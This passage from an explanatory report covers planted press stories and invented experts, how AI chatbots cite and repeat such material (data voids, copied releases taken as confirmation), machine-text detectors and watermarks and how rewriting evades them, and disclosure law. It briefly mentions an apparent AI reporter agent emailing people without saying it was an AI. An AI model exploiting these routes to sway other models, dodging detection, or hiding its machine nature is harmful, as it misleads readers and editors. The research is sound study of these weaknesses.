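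The newer study by Chen and Koudas, which shares two researchers with this one, found almost the reverse for ChatGPT, which gave 64% of its citations to internet providers' own websites. The questions were about topics such as prices and customer support, for which the provider's website is the obvious source. Gemini answered many of the same questions but gave only 17% of its citations to providers' sites. Perplexity cited nothing in 96% of its answers. The value of press coverage therefore depends heavily on the question and the assistant, and an agency that quotes only the 2025 figures is overselling press coverage.

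Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, examined more than 366,000 citations from models made by OpenAI, Perplexity and Google, and found that only 9% went to news sources. Most of those went to a few outlets, and low-credibility outlets seldom appeared. A planted story in a national paper is probably much more likely to be cited than the same story in an obscure one.

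Coverage seems to matter most for companies the model has little information about. Chen and Koudas also studied small firms that sell software to architects and builders. When ChatGPT cited an independent page that named one of these firms, the odds that its answer named the firm were about 40 times higher, compared with about four times higher for the large internet providers. If ChatGPT would otherwise name a firm in 2% of its answers, multiplying the odds by 40 would raise that to about 45%, and multiplying them by four would raise it to about 8%. This is an association, and part of it may arise because the model was already searching for the firm.

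Unknown companies still start at a disadvantage. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) found that AI search engines recommend market leaders too often, and that searching the web doesn't correct this because the models tend to put popular brands in their queries. Rewriting pages to appeal to the models didn't significantly improve ranking. Chen and Koudas likewise found no reliable benefit from the question-and-answer boxes and summary panels that consultants often recommend. Larkfield would gain a lot if ChatGPT found its article, but ChatGPT may search for its larger rivals instead.

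### Press releases and copies as evidence

A press release is sometimes enough to get a product recommended in an AI answer. The Tyee's *How Companies Hijack AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a consultant who wrote *Get Found*, a book on search engine optimisation, and paid about $80 for a release that called it "bestselling". Hundreds of sites republished the release, including the Associated Press and the Globe and Mail. When another consultant, Edward Sturm, searched Google for bestselling books on the subject, its AI summary recommended *Get Found* and cited the republished releases.

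Sturm makes his living in the same industry, and this was one search on a narrow subject. It still shows a weakness in models, which may treat each copy of the same release as another source that agrees. A person who saw the release on three websites would probably notice that the wording was identical.

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested whether models make this mistake. They invented people, made up false claims about them, and asked four models whether each claim was true. Before answering, a model saw either one news report or three. The figures below are the percentages of false claims that each model accepted:

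| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three reports in different words | Three copies and a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The two smaller models, Llama and phi4, treated copies of a report as confirmation even when a note identified them as coming from one source. Llama accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from a single outlet, so it was responding to the number of outlets. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost any claim after a single report. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most careful and accepted none of the claims when the note was included, but without it accepted every claim that appeared in three different wordings.

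That last result matters because newsrooms now use language models to reword shared stories, as Reach does with Guten. If three newspapers each reword the same release, a model could treat them as independent reports that reached the same conclusion. Copying is common even without rewording. In a sample of 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019, Metales and colleagues matched 18.9% to a near-copy at another outlet.

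The test is limited because all four models are well behind current ones and had only the reports to go on, since the people were invented. The models accepted true statements about those people at nearly the same rate as false ones. A model that already knows a lot about a subject is harder to sway.

### Falsehoods that chatbots repeat

Researchers have also tested whether chatbots repeat falsehoods already on the web. Many of the published figures come from NewsGuard, which rates news sites and benefits from concern about the problem because it sells related services to AI companies. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims in the news and reports that the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), NewsGuard's rate had doubled in the year to August 2025,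 as developers gave chatbots access to the web and trained them to decline fewer questions. Part of that increase came from chatbots answering more questions, since a chatbot that refuses to answer can't repeat a falsehood.

In a NewsGuard audit, *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) found that chatbots repeated pro-China falsehoods 33% of the time when asked in Mandarin and 24% when asked in English. They attribute the gap to the sources available in each language. A planted story might therefore influence chatbot answers more in a language with fewer independent outlets.

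In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated claims from the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, in 33% of answers. Some people took this as evidence that Russia was "grooming" the models by flooding the web with false articles. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 questions to four chatbots. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported the false claims, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with some warning. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for wording some of them to get around the chatbots' safeguards, and for counting answers as repeating a claim even when they had flagged it as disinformation.

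All 34 answers that cited Pravda sites responded to very specific questions, such as ones about supposed biological laboratories in Armenia. Few reliable outlets had covered these subjects, so the Pravda sites were among the only pages a search could find. The researchers call this lack of coverage a data void and conclude that it explains the citations better than deliberate grooming does.

The distinction matters less to someone planting a story. A small company that no journalist has covered is also a data void, and a single article can fill it. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create such gaps deliberately.

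NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a test done with NewsGuard, found that chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. Morgan Wack, who led the DC Weekly study, told NPR that the fair comparison is with existing search engines, which were never neutral either.

Accurate reading doesn't protect an assistant from a false source. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC News stories published the same day. Four got more than 90% right. More than 70% of all errors occurred because a chatbot found the wrong page or no useful page. When a chatbot found the right page, it almost always extracted the correct answer. A chatbot that reads this well would also report a planted article accurately, including its mistakes. The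 chatbots did much worse when the question contained a subtle error, and the weakest one accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

Most of these tests use claims that fact-checkers have already examined, so a chatbot can find a page that corrects them. But no published correction exists for most public relations material. If an article quotes an invented pest controller who recommends essential oils for rats, a search may find that article and nothing that disputes it. A chatbot that debunks three-quarters of Russian falsehoods could easily do worse on household tips.

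### From the pitch to a changed opinion

None of these experiments follows a covert placement from the pitch to a changed opinion. To do that, researchers would have to record which editors received the pitch and which ran the story, then ask its readers what they thought before and several weeks after reading it. They would also need to question similar people whose local paper had not run the story.

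Ethics are the main obstacle to running such an experiment in real newspapers. Goldstein and colleagues told participants at the end of the survey that the articles were propaganda. Researchers who planted a false story in a real newspaper would deceive its editor and could not reach every reader afterward to correct it. They could instead send an honest press release to a randomly chosen half of the papers willing to take part. That would measure how the coverage affects opinion, but not the added effect of hiding the client.

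The effect on AI answers would be easier to measure. Researchers could ask several assistants the same questions every day for a month before an article appears and for several months afterwards. They would need to repeat the questions many times, because the pages an assistant cites can change within a day even when nobody has published anything new.

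## Detecting machine-written text and false sources

An editor who doubts a pitch can test the text or check the person who supposedly sent it. Testing the text takes seconds, and the best tools now make few mistakes on ordinary articles. Checking the person takes longer, but investigators exposed Barbara Santini, Dr Manuel Godsin and the publicist June Barton this way.

### How a detector works

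A machine-text detector gives a text a score, usually between 0 and 1, and labels it AI-written if the score reaches a set threshold. To build a trained detector such as Pangram, developers collect human-written texts, preferably from before ChatGPT existed, and have language models write others of similar length on the same subjects. Training then adjusts the detector until its scores separate the two groups. Epoch AI reports that Pangram also uses "hard-negative mining", which means finding human texts that the detector wrongly flags and retraining it on them.

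Other detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model can estimate the probability of each word given the words before it, and those probabilities combine into a measure called perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of the words)

If a language model assigns every word in a text a one-in-ten chance, the text's perplexity is 10. Language models tend to choose likely words, so low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the text. GPTZero, another commercial detector, uses perplexity and how much it varies through the text.

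People can write predictably too. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist, explains in NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) that text from a model's training data is unusually predictable to that model. This may be why one detector rated passages from a 2019 book by the science blogger Janelle Shane as machine-written with 98.7% confidence.

Three measures describe a detector's performance:

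- false positive rate = human-written texts flagged ÷ all human-written texts
- recall = machine-written texts flagged ÷ all machine-written texts
- precision = machine-written texts flagged ÷ all texts flagged

Raising a detector's threshold reduces false positives but also lets more AI text through. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), raising Pangram's threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 cut its false positive rate from 0.1% to zero but increased the share of Claude Opus 4 text it missed from 1.2% to 2.9%.

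### Tests of the leading detectors

Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020, including 300 news articles, and had four language models write a matching version of each. Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors on 495 older passages of about 500 words, by 99 writers, and on new passages from three models. The models wrote some of the new passages in response to a short, plain request and others in imitation of a particular author.

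| Detector | Human news articles flagged (Jabarian and Imas) | AI news articles missed (Jabarian and Imas) | Human passages flagged (Epoch AI) | Plain AI passages missed (Epoch AI) | AI imitations missed (Epoch AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1% | 0–0.3% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 1.0% | 0–1.7% | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 0.3% | 0–1.0% | 4% | under 1% | 18% |
| RoBERTa (free) | 78% | 6–14% | – | – | – |

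The news figures overstate the performance of all four tools, because Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold that worked best for each tool on these same texts. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, Originality.ai missed 37% of all the texts Claude Opus 4 wrote. The imitation results matter for op-eds, because a ghostwriter who gives a model an executive's past articles is asking for much the same kind of imitation.

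If a test finds no false positives in *n* human-written texts, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. For Epoch AI's 495 passages, that is 0.6%, and perhaps a little more because each writer supplied five of them.

*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, using 36,427 documents from 24 collections. Pangram 4.1 caught about 97% of the fully AI-written documents and flagged none of the 9,687 English texts written by people, so its true error rate on such texts is probably below 0.03%. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker.

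General-purpose chatbots now do about as well. Given only a text and instructions, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon also caught 97% and flagged one human text. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol came close and cost $27 per thousand documents, compared with $376 for Pangram. An editor who pastes a pitch into an older chatbot may get a much less reliable answer. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was right about the prose only 55% of the time.

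### Short, edited and translated text

An expert's comment in a news story is often only two sentences long. Jabarian and Imas also tested passages under 50 words, and Pangram missed 22% of the news passages by Claude Opus 4 and 11% of those by Gemini 2.0 Flash. Judging from the percentages, there were only nine passages from each model, and Pangram missed two by Claude and one by Gemini. GPTZero missed four of the nine by Claude.

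*Pangram 4 review* (Kharisma, 2026) notes that the detector's maker does not intend it for texts under 50 words or templated writing. Many press releases follow a template, so a detector's published accuracy may not apply to them.

When a person writes a text and a model edits it, a detector's error rate depends on what counts as AI writing. In one collection that Desai and colleagues used, the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words, but the edited texts are still classed as AI prose. Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only above a certain amount of editing. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that Pangram flagged 64–80% of research abstracts that a model had lightly edited, and GPTZero flagged 38–49%. These flags are errors if the rule forbids only AI-written articles, but not if it forbids any use of AI.

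The "mixed" label is also less reliable than the "AI" label. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low false positive rates for both detectors' "AI" labels. Counting GPTZero's "mixed" labels and low-confidence results as well raised its false positive rate about tenfold. Most of the flagged op-eds in the American newspaper audit carried Pangram's "mixed" label.

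Desai and colleagues tried to separate the wording of a text from its ideas, meaning the claims, events and structure its author chose. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified the origin of the ideas in 97% of 860 sampled documents. A similar tool might eventually distinguish someone who had a model tidy up their argument from someone who had the model supply the argument. But the examples of human prose built on a model's ideas were short stories, so the result may not apply to op-eds.

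Translation makes detectors less reliable too. Russell and colleagues had a model translate 300 English newspaper articles into 12 languages and ran the translations through Pangram. The AI scores fell by 13% on average, and the verdict matched the English version's in 83% of cases. Pangram's developer also reports slightly more false positives on human writing that has been through Google Translate.

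Free detectors can fail badly outside English. One popular tool flagged 81.4% of human-written passages in Kazakh as AI-generated, according to *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026). Another caught only 15% of the AI text in a multilingual test reported in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026). An editor in Lima or Buenos Aires therefore can't assume a tool tested on American news will work on a translated op-ed.

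Studies disagree about how well detectors catch AI text that software has rewritten to look human. In Jabarian and Imas's test, one commercial detector lost little accuracy, while another missed about half of the rewritten text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* found that detectors missed more than 96% of it. Both the detectors and the rewriting software change often, so these figures are unlikely to last. When a sender may be trying to disguise AI text, a detector's "human" label is weak evidence that a person wrote it.

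### A thousand pitches

In a hypothetical case, an editor receives 1,000 pitches, 600 written by a language model and 400 by people. The editor's detector has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, so it flags 540 of the 600 and 4 of the 400. Of those 544 flags, 540 are correct, a precision of 99.3%.

Now suppose that 20 of the pitches come from invented experts and that a model wrote all 20. The detector flags 18 of them, which is 3.3% of the 544 flagged pitches. The other 526 come from real experts, including the four who wrote their own pitches.

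Even a perfect detector of AI text would do little to expose deception, because so many honest people use AI. It would flag all 600 machine-written pitches, and the 20 invented experts would make up 3.3% of those, compared with 2% of all pitches.

Precision also falls when AI text is rare, even if the detector stays the same:

| Machine-written pitches per 1,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
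|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 540 | 4 | 99% |
| 100 | 90 | 9 | 91% |
| 10 | 9 | about 10 | 48% |

An editor whose contributors almost never use AI could therefore be wrong about half of the people the tool flags. In *Pangram is not an oracle*, Emily (2026) discusses what can be inferred about a single text from a tool's overall accuracy, after a critic used Pangram's result to accuse a literary prizewinner of using AI.

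### Checking the source

Source checks look for traces that a real person would probably have left, and each of them has caught somebody:

| Check | What it exposed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Professional register | Charlotte Cremers, a supposed London GP, was not on the medical register | Many occupations have no register |
| University and publication records | Neither Norway's research database nor the university library had any record of Dr Manuel Godsin | Some real experts have published nothing |
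| Reverse image search | The picture on a pastry chef's phone account showed a man who worked in search optimisation | A newly generated face has no earlier copies to find |
| Domain ownership | June Barton's email domain led to Movchan Agency's website | Owners can keep their registration details private |
| Live call | Barbara Santini was "unable to take calls" | A company can put a real employee on the phone |
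| Shared wording or design | Three agencies had the same website design | Honest firms also buy templates |

Waugh found that the three agencies in the last row each had an apparently unfinished website and links to Romanian companies. One of them had won wide coverage in Britain for a story about lottery winners who lost their tickets, but the winners don't seem to exist either.

A name on a register shows that a doctor exists, but not that the doctor sent the email. A reporter can check by finding the surgery's phone number independently and asking for the doctor. The number in the email isn't reliable, because an impostor would have supplied their own.

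A long list of publications can be misleading too. The Sun deleted a story quoting the perfume expert Esme Gelder after Waugh and Ponsford queried it. Gelder had articles on three lifestyle websites, which might have reassured a hurried reporter, but Pangram labelled every article Waugh and Ponsford tested as fully AI-generated. Membership of a professional body or a job at a known hospital is better evidence, because someone other than the expert has to confirm it.

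A phone call can also clear a suspected source. When Press Gazette rang a dating website about a commentator it doubted, it learned that a real member of staff was behind the comments.

If the expert is real but the quote is in doubt, the simplest check is to ask the expert. CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) describes how Menno van den Bos, a freelancer, became suspicious of an article in the Dutch press and contacted the organisation it discussed. The journalist responsible apologised for using AI to fabricate quotes.

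None of these checks has a measured false positive rate. NeoMam could not verify 57% of the home improvement experts in its study, but some of them are probably real tradespeople, so failing to find someone is only a reason to ask for more evidence.

Even a fairly crude source check can beat an excellent text detector at finding invented experts. Suppose the editor in the example offers all 1,000 senders a short video call. If 5% of the 980 real experts (49 people) can't or won't take part, and 18 of the 20 invented ones fail to appear, the invented experts make up 18 of the 67 absentees, or 27%. That is about eight times the detector's 3.3%, because honest experts have much less reason to avoid a call than to use AI. These rates are assumptions, and software that imitates a face or voice could make the call less useful.

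Calling 1,000 people for five minutes each would take more than 80 hours, but the editor only needs to call the few whose comments the paper is about to print.

### Articles with a common client

If a landlords' association has 40 real members sign 40 differently worded op-eds, checking each author separately won't reveal the campaign. Someone would have to compare the articles across outlets. Most research on coordinated campaigns concerns social media, where researchers can compare accounts' posting times, shared links and follower lists, but op-eds provide less data to compare.

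Software that compares exact wording would miss the 40 articles, but software that compares meaning could group articles that make similar points. An investigator would still have to look for a connection between the authors, such as membership of the same association, an unusual statistic they all use or a publicist who contacted several of the papers.

The number of comparisons makes false matches hard to avoid. A collection of 10,000 op-eds contains about 50 million pairs. If the software wrongly matches one pair in 100,000, it produces about 500 false matches. The association's 40 articles form 780 pairs and would stand out as a cluster, but a client who placed five articles would add only ten pairs to the 500 false matches.

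Similar style is poor evidence that texts were written for the same client. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that AI-written text has a recognisable style, so two strangers who use the same chatbot may sound like one author. Desai and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5.5 identified which company's model had written a text 98% of the time for models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. That shows which product the writers used, but millions of unconnected people use the same products.

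The same study found that models can sometimes name a human author from a single text. Claude Fable 5.2 named a co-author of 46% of the research papers it was given. In principle, this could reveal that one ghostwriter was behind several bylines. But it works only for people whose writing is well represented in the model's training data, and Opus 5.5 did not identify the writer of any of the 91 stories by unknown authors. A publicist who has never published under their own name would probably stay hidden. The method could also expose an anonymous whistleblower.

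Link-building campaigns, like MyJobQuote's, are easier to trace than campaigns to sway opinion, because every article has to name or link to the client. An op-ed against a rent law, for example, doesn't have to mention the landlords' association behind it.

### Provenance marks

A provenance mark records where a file or text came from, so nobody has to guess from its style. For a photograph, the mark can be a signed record stored in the image file or a visible label, like the watermark in June Barton's portrait. Text seldom keeps such a mark. When a publicist copies a paragraph from a document into an email, and an editor copies it into a publishing system, only the words and perhaps some formatting survive.

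A mark in plain text therefore has to be in the choice of words. In one common method, a secret key divides the model's vocabulary into two halves before each word, and the model favours one half too slightly for a reader to notice. Software with the key counts the words from the favoured half, which should make up about 50% of ordinary writing.

Suppose a watermarked model picks favoured words 70% of the time. A 200-word passage would contain about 140 of them, compared with about 100 by chance. An ordinary passage would reach 140 less than once in ten million times, so the watermark would be clear. A 40-word quote would contain about 28, compared with 20 by chance. About one ordinary quote in 120 would reach 28, so a newspaper that tested 1,200 human-written quotes could expect about ten false alarms.

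Watermarks are weaker in press releases because names, dates, prices and job titles leave the model no choice of word, so those words can't carry the mark. An editor who cuts or rewrites sentences weakens the watermark further. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) notes that researchers are still trading off ease of detection against text quality and resistance to changes.

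The method also depends on developers adding the mark and letting others test for it, and people who run a freely downloadable model on their own computers may be able to leave it out. A missing mark therefore doesn't show that a person wrote the text. Even a perfect mark would have the same limit as a perfect detector, because it would appear in the honest charity's press release as well as the invented expert's.

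### The cost of errors

Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, sent a prospective client a writing sample and was told that several detectors had flagged it. She told NPR that she had written it all herself. The client hired someone else but said the detectors were not the deciding factor. McGraw now avoids dashes and leaves out some commas, hoping to make her writing look more human.

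People writing in a second language may face a greater risk of being wrongly flagged. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) summarises a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors read 91 essays by non-native English speakers. The detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays on average, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. Schnell, the Dartmouth provost, has a personal interest in the subject because Pangram rated his own op-ed 100% AI, but he acknowledges that the experiment's results may not apply to current tools.

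More recent work shows that false positive rates depend heavily on the detector. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT was released, and found false positive rates from zero to 100%. They then retested the manuscripts after a professional editor had improved the English. One detector's rate fell from 16.7% to 7.6%, and another's rose from 25.2% to 31.6%, although the writers and the content were the same. One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

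The 13 detectors did not include Pangram, GPTZero or Originality.ai. Pangram (2026) says that version 3.3 reduced false positives on non-native English, but this is the company's own claim. A small newsroom that picks a free tool to save money could end up with one that often flags non-native English as machine-written, and turn away half of its immigrant contributors without noticing.

Small organisations can lose out even when the detector is right. A village charity's only volunteer might use a chatbot to tidy up a press release without hiding who sent it. If the local paper deletes everything a detector flags, the charity's real event goes unreported and nobody tells the volunteer why. A large company can avoid this by paying a publicist to rewrite the release or ring the editor.

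Failing to detect an invented expert also causes harm, mostly to readers, which is a good reason to check health, money and safety advice most strictly.

Editors can also limit the damage by rejecting suspected AI-written work without accusing the writer. Neil Clarke edits the science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld. Its monthly submissions had doubled from about 1,100 by February 2023, as people began sending in AI-written stories. He doesn't use detectors to screen manuscripts, but thinks they could help overwhelmed editors who check the results. "Submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation," he told NPR. A rejected writer can submit the piece elsewhere, but other editors may hear about a public accusation.

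## What must be disclosed, and to whom

Editors would need detectors and image searches less if senders had to disclose who they were, who had paid them and how they wrote the text. Some laws require part of this, but most of them cover advertising, elections or foreign governments, so they leave large gaps in the rules for articles that newspapers print without being paid.

### Paid articles

Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, it is always unlawful to pay for editorial content that promotes a product without making the payment clear. Britain kept the ban after leaving the EU, and it is now part of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine a company that breaks the ban up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court.

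Payment can take forms other than money. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an article in the German edition of Grazia about a shopping evening at Peek & Cloppenburg, a clothing retailer that had let the magazine use its photographs for free. The court held that providing the photographs could count as payment if they had a monetary value and were clearly linked to the article. Press releases often come with free photographs too, but a hospital that sends one picture to 40 newspapers isn't obviously trading it for a particular story.

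The directive is aimed at the company that pays. In 2013, the same court held that the directive did not govern a Stuttgart newspaper that had run sponsored articles about other companies' products. National press laws can cover publishers in such cases, and German ones require them to mark paid items as advertisements.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a disguised advertisement as a deceptive commercial practice. Its Endorsement Guides require people who recommend a product to disclose any connection to the seller that readers wouldn't expect and that might affect how much they trust the recommendation. In 2018, the PR firm Creaxion and the publisher of Inside Gymnastics magazine settled FTC charges that they had passed off paid promotion of a mosquito repellent as independent journalism. Both accepted orders not to do so again. A 1912 postal law also makes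 it an offence for newspapers and magazines that use a special mailing rate to print paid articles without marking them "advertisement".

American broadcasters have a wider duty to disclose. Under section 317 of the Communications Act, a station that receives anything of value for airing an item must say so and name the sponsor. If the item concerns politics or a controversial public issue, the duty can apply even when the station received only the script. A radio station that accepts a free script opposing a rent law, offered to get it on air, must name the supplier, while a newspaper can print a free article on the same subject without saying who drafted it.

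Most covert placements that journalists have exposed in Britain fall outside these rules. MyJobQuote's experts, for example, gave newspapers free comments, and nobody has reported that the company paid an outlet to run them.

### The client behind an article

The US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) of 1938 is the law that comes closest to requiring publicists to name their clients. It covers anyone who does political work or public relations in the United States for a foreign principal, which can be a government, a company or a private person, according to the Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The agent must register within ten days of agreeing to do the work, and before starting it. A wilful violation can bring up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000.

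Registered agents must also label what they send out. *Filing and labeling of political propaganda* (2023), a section of the U.S. Code, requires a conspicuous statement that the agent is distributing the material for the foreign principal. The agent must file copies with the Justice Department within 48 hours, and the department makes them public. A newspaper editor could therefore learn about the client from the label or the government's website.

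FARA has a large exemption for private, non-political trade. A publicist announcing a German carmaker's new model would probably qualify, but one placing op-eds against American tariffs on German cars might not. Agents for private foreign clients can also avoid FARA by registering as lobbyists under a different law, as long as a foreign government or political party isn't the main beneficiary.

The labelling duty applies only to agents "within the United States". If the Russian user who wrote Dr Manuel Godsin's articles had emailed one to an editor in Ohio, that provision would not have required a label. It would have required one from an American publicist who sent the same article for the same client.

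The FARA rules may soon change. In January 2025, the Justice Department proposed regulations that would define "informational materials", the items that need a label, for the first time (FARA.us, *DOJ Finally Publishes Proposed Revisions to FARA Regulations*). In August 2026, it said it was considering a final version that would adopt many of the proposals, clarify how to label digital media and widen the exemptions that companies use. The department has given no publication date, according to a briefing by the law firm Covington, *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026), which adds that observers widely thought an earlier attorney general's directive had curtailed criminal enforcement.

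Britain's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme, in force since July 2025, covers a narrower range of clients but also applies to senders abroad. Under its political influence tier, anyone whom a foreign power directs to try to influence British politics must register the arrangement within 28 days. The Home Office's *Guidance on the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme* (2025) gives the example of a lobbying firm that a foreign environment ministry hires to publish articles supporting a new British policy. The firm must register if the articles don't mention the ministry, but not if they state clearly that the ministry directed them.

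An article written abroad for a British newspaper can count too. But the scheme doesn't cover a private foreign company, or even a state-owned one unless a government is directing the work. This tier covers elections, national politicians and central or devolved government, so articles about a local council's decision fall outside it. Recognised news publishers are exempt.

Neither scheme would have helped most readers of the Chinese articles in Peru or the Russian ones in South Africa, because each protects its own country's politics.

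British and American law requires much less disclosure for domestic clients. The US Lobbying Disclosure Act covers direct contact with federal officials but not articles meant for the public, although some states require reports on campaigns that urge citizens to contact legislators. Britain's register of consultant lobbyists likewise covers only direct communication with ministers and the most senior civil servants. An American company that wants to defeat a federal bill can therefore pay for 40 op-eds without disclosing them under either FARA or the Lobbying Disclosure Act.

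The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, may go further. It requires messages designed to influence an election or a law to carry a label naming the sponsor, whether the sponsor is foreign or domestic. Opinion articles under an editor's control are exempt unless someone pays specifically for their preparation or publication. On a plain reading, an op-ed that a company pays a PR firm to write against a bill could need a label even if the newspaper runs it for free.

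### Invented people

Neither Britain nor America has a general law against inventing a person. Several laws prohibit doing so to sell something, but they cover fake customers better than fake experts.

The FTC's rule on reviews and testimonials, in force since October 2024, bans testimonials from customers who don't exist, including testimonials written by a language model. Penalties can exceed $50,000 per violation. British and EU law also ban fake consumer reviews. These rules may not cover MyJobQuote's invented pest controller, who gave advice and didn't claim to be a satisfied customer.

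Wider bans on misleading marketing could still apply if the deception was likely to change what a consumer bought. That is easier to show when an invented dermatologist recommends the client's own cream than when an invented gardener explains how to prune roses, because a reader can follow the pruning advice without buying anything.

Some job titles have their own legal protection. Britain's Medical Act 1983 makes it an offence to pretend to be a registered doctor. That offence could apply to whoever sent comments under the name Charlotte Cremers, the supposed London GP.

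Fraud law fits best when someone tries to get money from the outlet. Under Britain's Fraud Act 2006, a person commits an offence by dishonestly making a false representation in order to gain money or property, even if nobody is deceived. Someone using the name Margaux Blanchard offered to write a £500 report from a town that doesn't exist. Whoever wrote that pitch may have committed the offence even though the editor never paid, assuming a British court had jurisdiction.

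An agency that offers a newspaper an invented expert for free takes no money from the newspaper. A British prosecutor could still argue that the agency lied to earn its client's fee, since the Fraud Act doesn't require the gain to come from the person deceived. American wire fraud law is harder to apply here, because the scheme must aim to take money or property from its victim. In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court held that depriving someone of information they need to make a business decision isn't enough. An editor who runs a quote they would have rejected had they known the truth has mostly lost that kind of information.

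### Machine authorship in the EU

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required some publishers of AI-written text to say so. Many companies had hoped for a general delay. An amendment a few days before that date postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but left these duties in place, according to the law firm Goodwin's briefing *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

Article 50(4) applies to text that a model generated or altered and that someone publishes to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The duty to disclose falls on the "deployer", the person or organisation that used the AI system professionally. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret "public interest" broadly. The term covers politics, public health, consumer safety and the economy, and even a lifestyle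 magazine article comparing diets for a disease. It doesn't cover ordinary advertising copy unless the copy makes claims about matters such as health or sustainability.

A press release emailed to a few chosen journalists probably needs no label under this provision, because professional correspondence isn't published text. The same release might need one if the company posts it on its website.

The main exception applies only if a person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Commission expects the review to include fact-checking by someone who knows the subject. Correcting the spelling or having another AI system edit the text isn't enough.

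The exception no longer applies if AI substantially rewrites an article after an editor has approved it. If an EU publisher used a tool like Reach's Guten to rewrite an approved article, an editor would have to review the new version or the publisher would have to label it.

Under Article 50(1), companies that supply AI systems must design them to tell people they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. In its guidelines, the Commission applies this to agents that manage correspondence and says they should also disclose the person on whose behalf they act. If Michael Chen, the apparent AI reporter for The Wire by Acutus, had emailed someone in the EU after the rules took effect, the email should have disclosed that Chen was an AI and whom it was acting for.

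For an editor, this may be more useful than a label on an article, because it concerns the sender as well as the text. But the guidelines aren't binding, and a court could reject the Commission's addition because Article 50(1) itself mentions only the artificial nature of the system. The guidelines also don't settle whether an agent acting for a PR firm must name the firm's client.

A publicist can avoid the disclosure duty by properly reviewing each message and sending it personally. The Commission warns suppliers not to rely on the mere possibility that a human will intervene. A tool that emails 300 journalists after one click and then sends reminders automatically would be a difficult case. The first email may count as the publicist's, but nobody reviews the reminders.

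The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower amount applies, so a PR agency with a turnover of €400,000 could be fined at most €12,000.

The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains how to comply and recommends an icon or label at the top of a text or near its headline. Signatories that rely on the human-review exception must have a policy for reviewing text and publish contact details for whoever is responsible. News organisations that already follow professional standards can use their existing procedures. About 190 companies and organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the Commission.

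Suppliers of AI systems must also put machine-readable marks in generated text. Systems already on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December that year to comply, so the duty has only just begun to apply to all systems.

### China and the United States

China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, cover text as well as images, sound and video. AI services must add visible labels to certain kinds of generated content and hidden labels to the file's metadata. People who post AI-generated material must declare it, and platforms must check for the hidden labels. The rules, unlike the EU's, make no exception for text that an editor has reviewed. A user can ask a service for text without a visible label, but the service must then keep a record of the request for at least six months.

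American law requires much less disclosure. California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text. Another California law prohibits people from hiding their use of a bot to sell something or influence a vote, but it applies to public websites and apps rather than emails to reporters.

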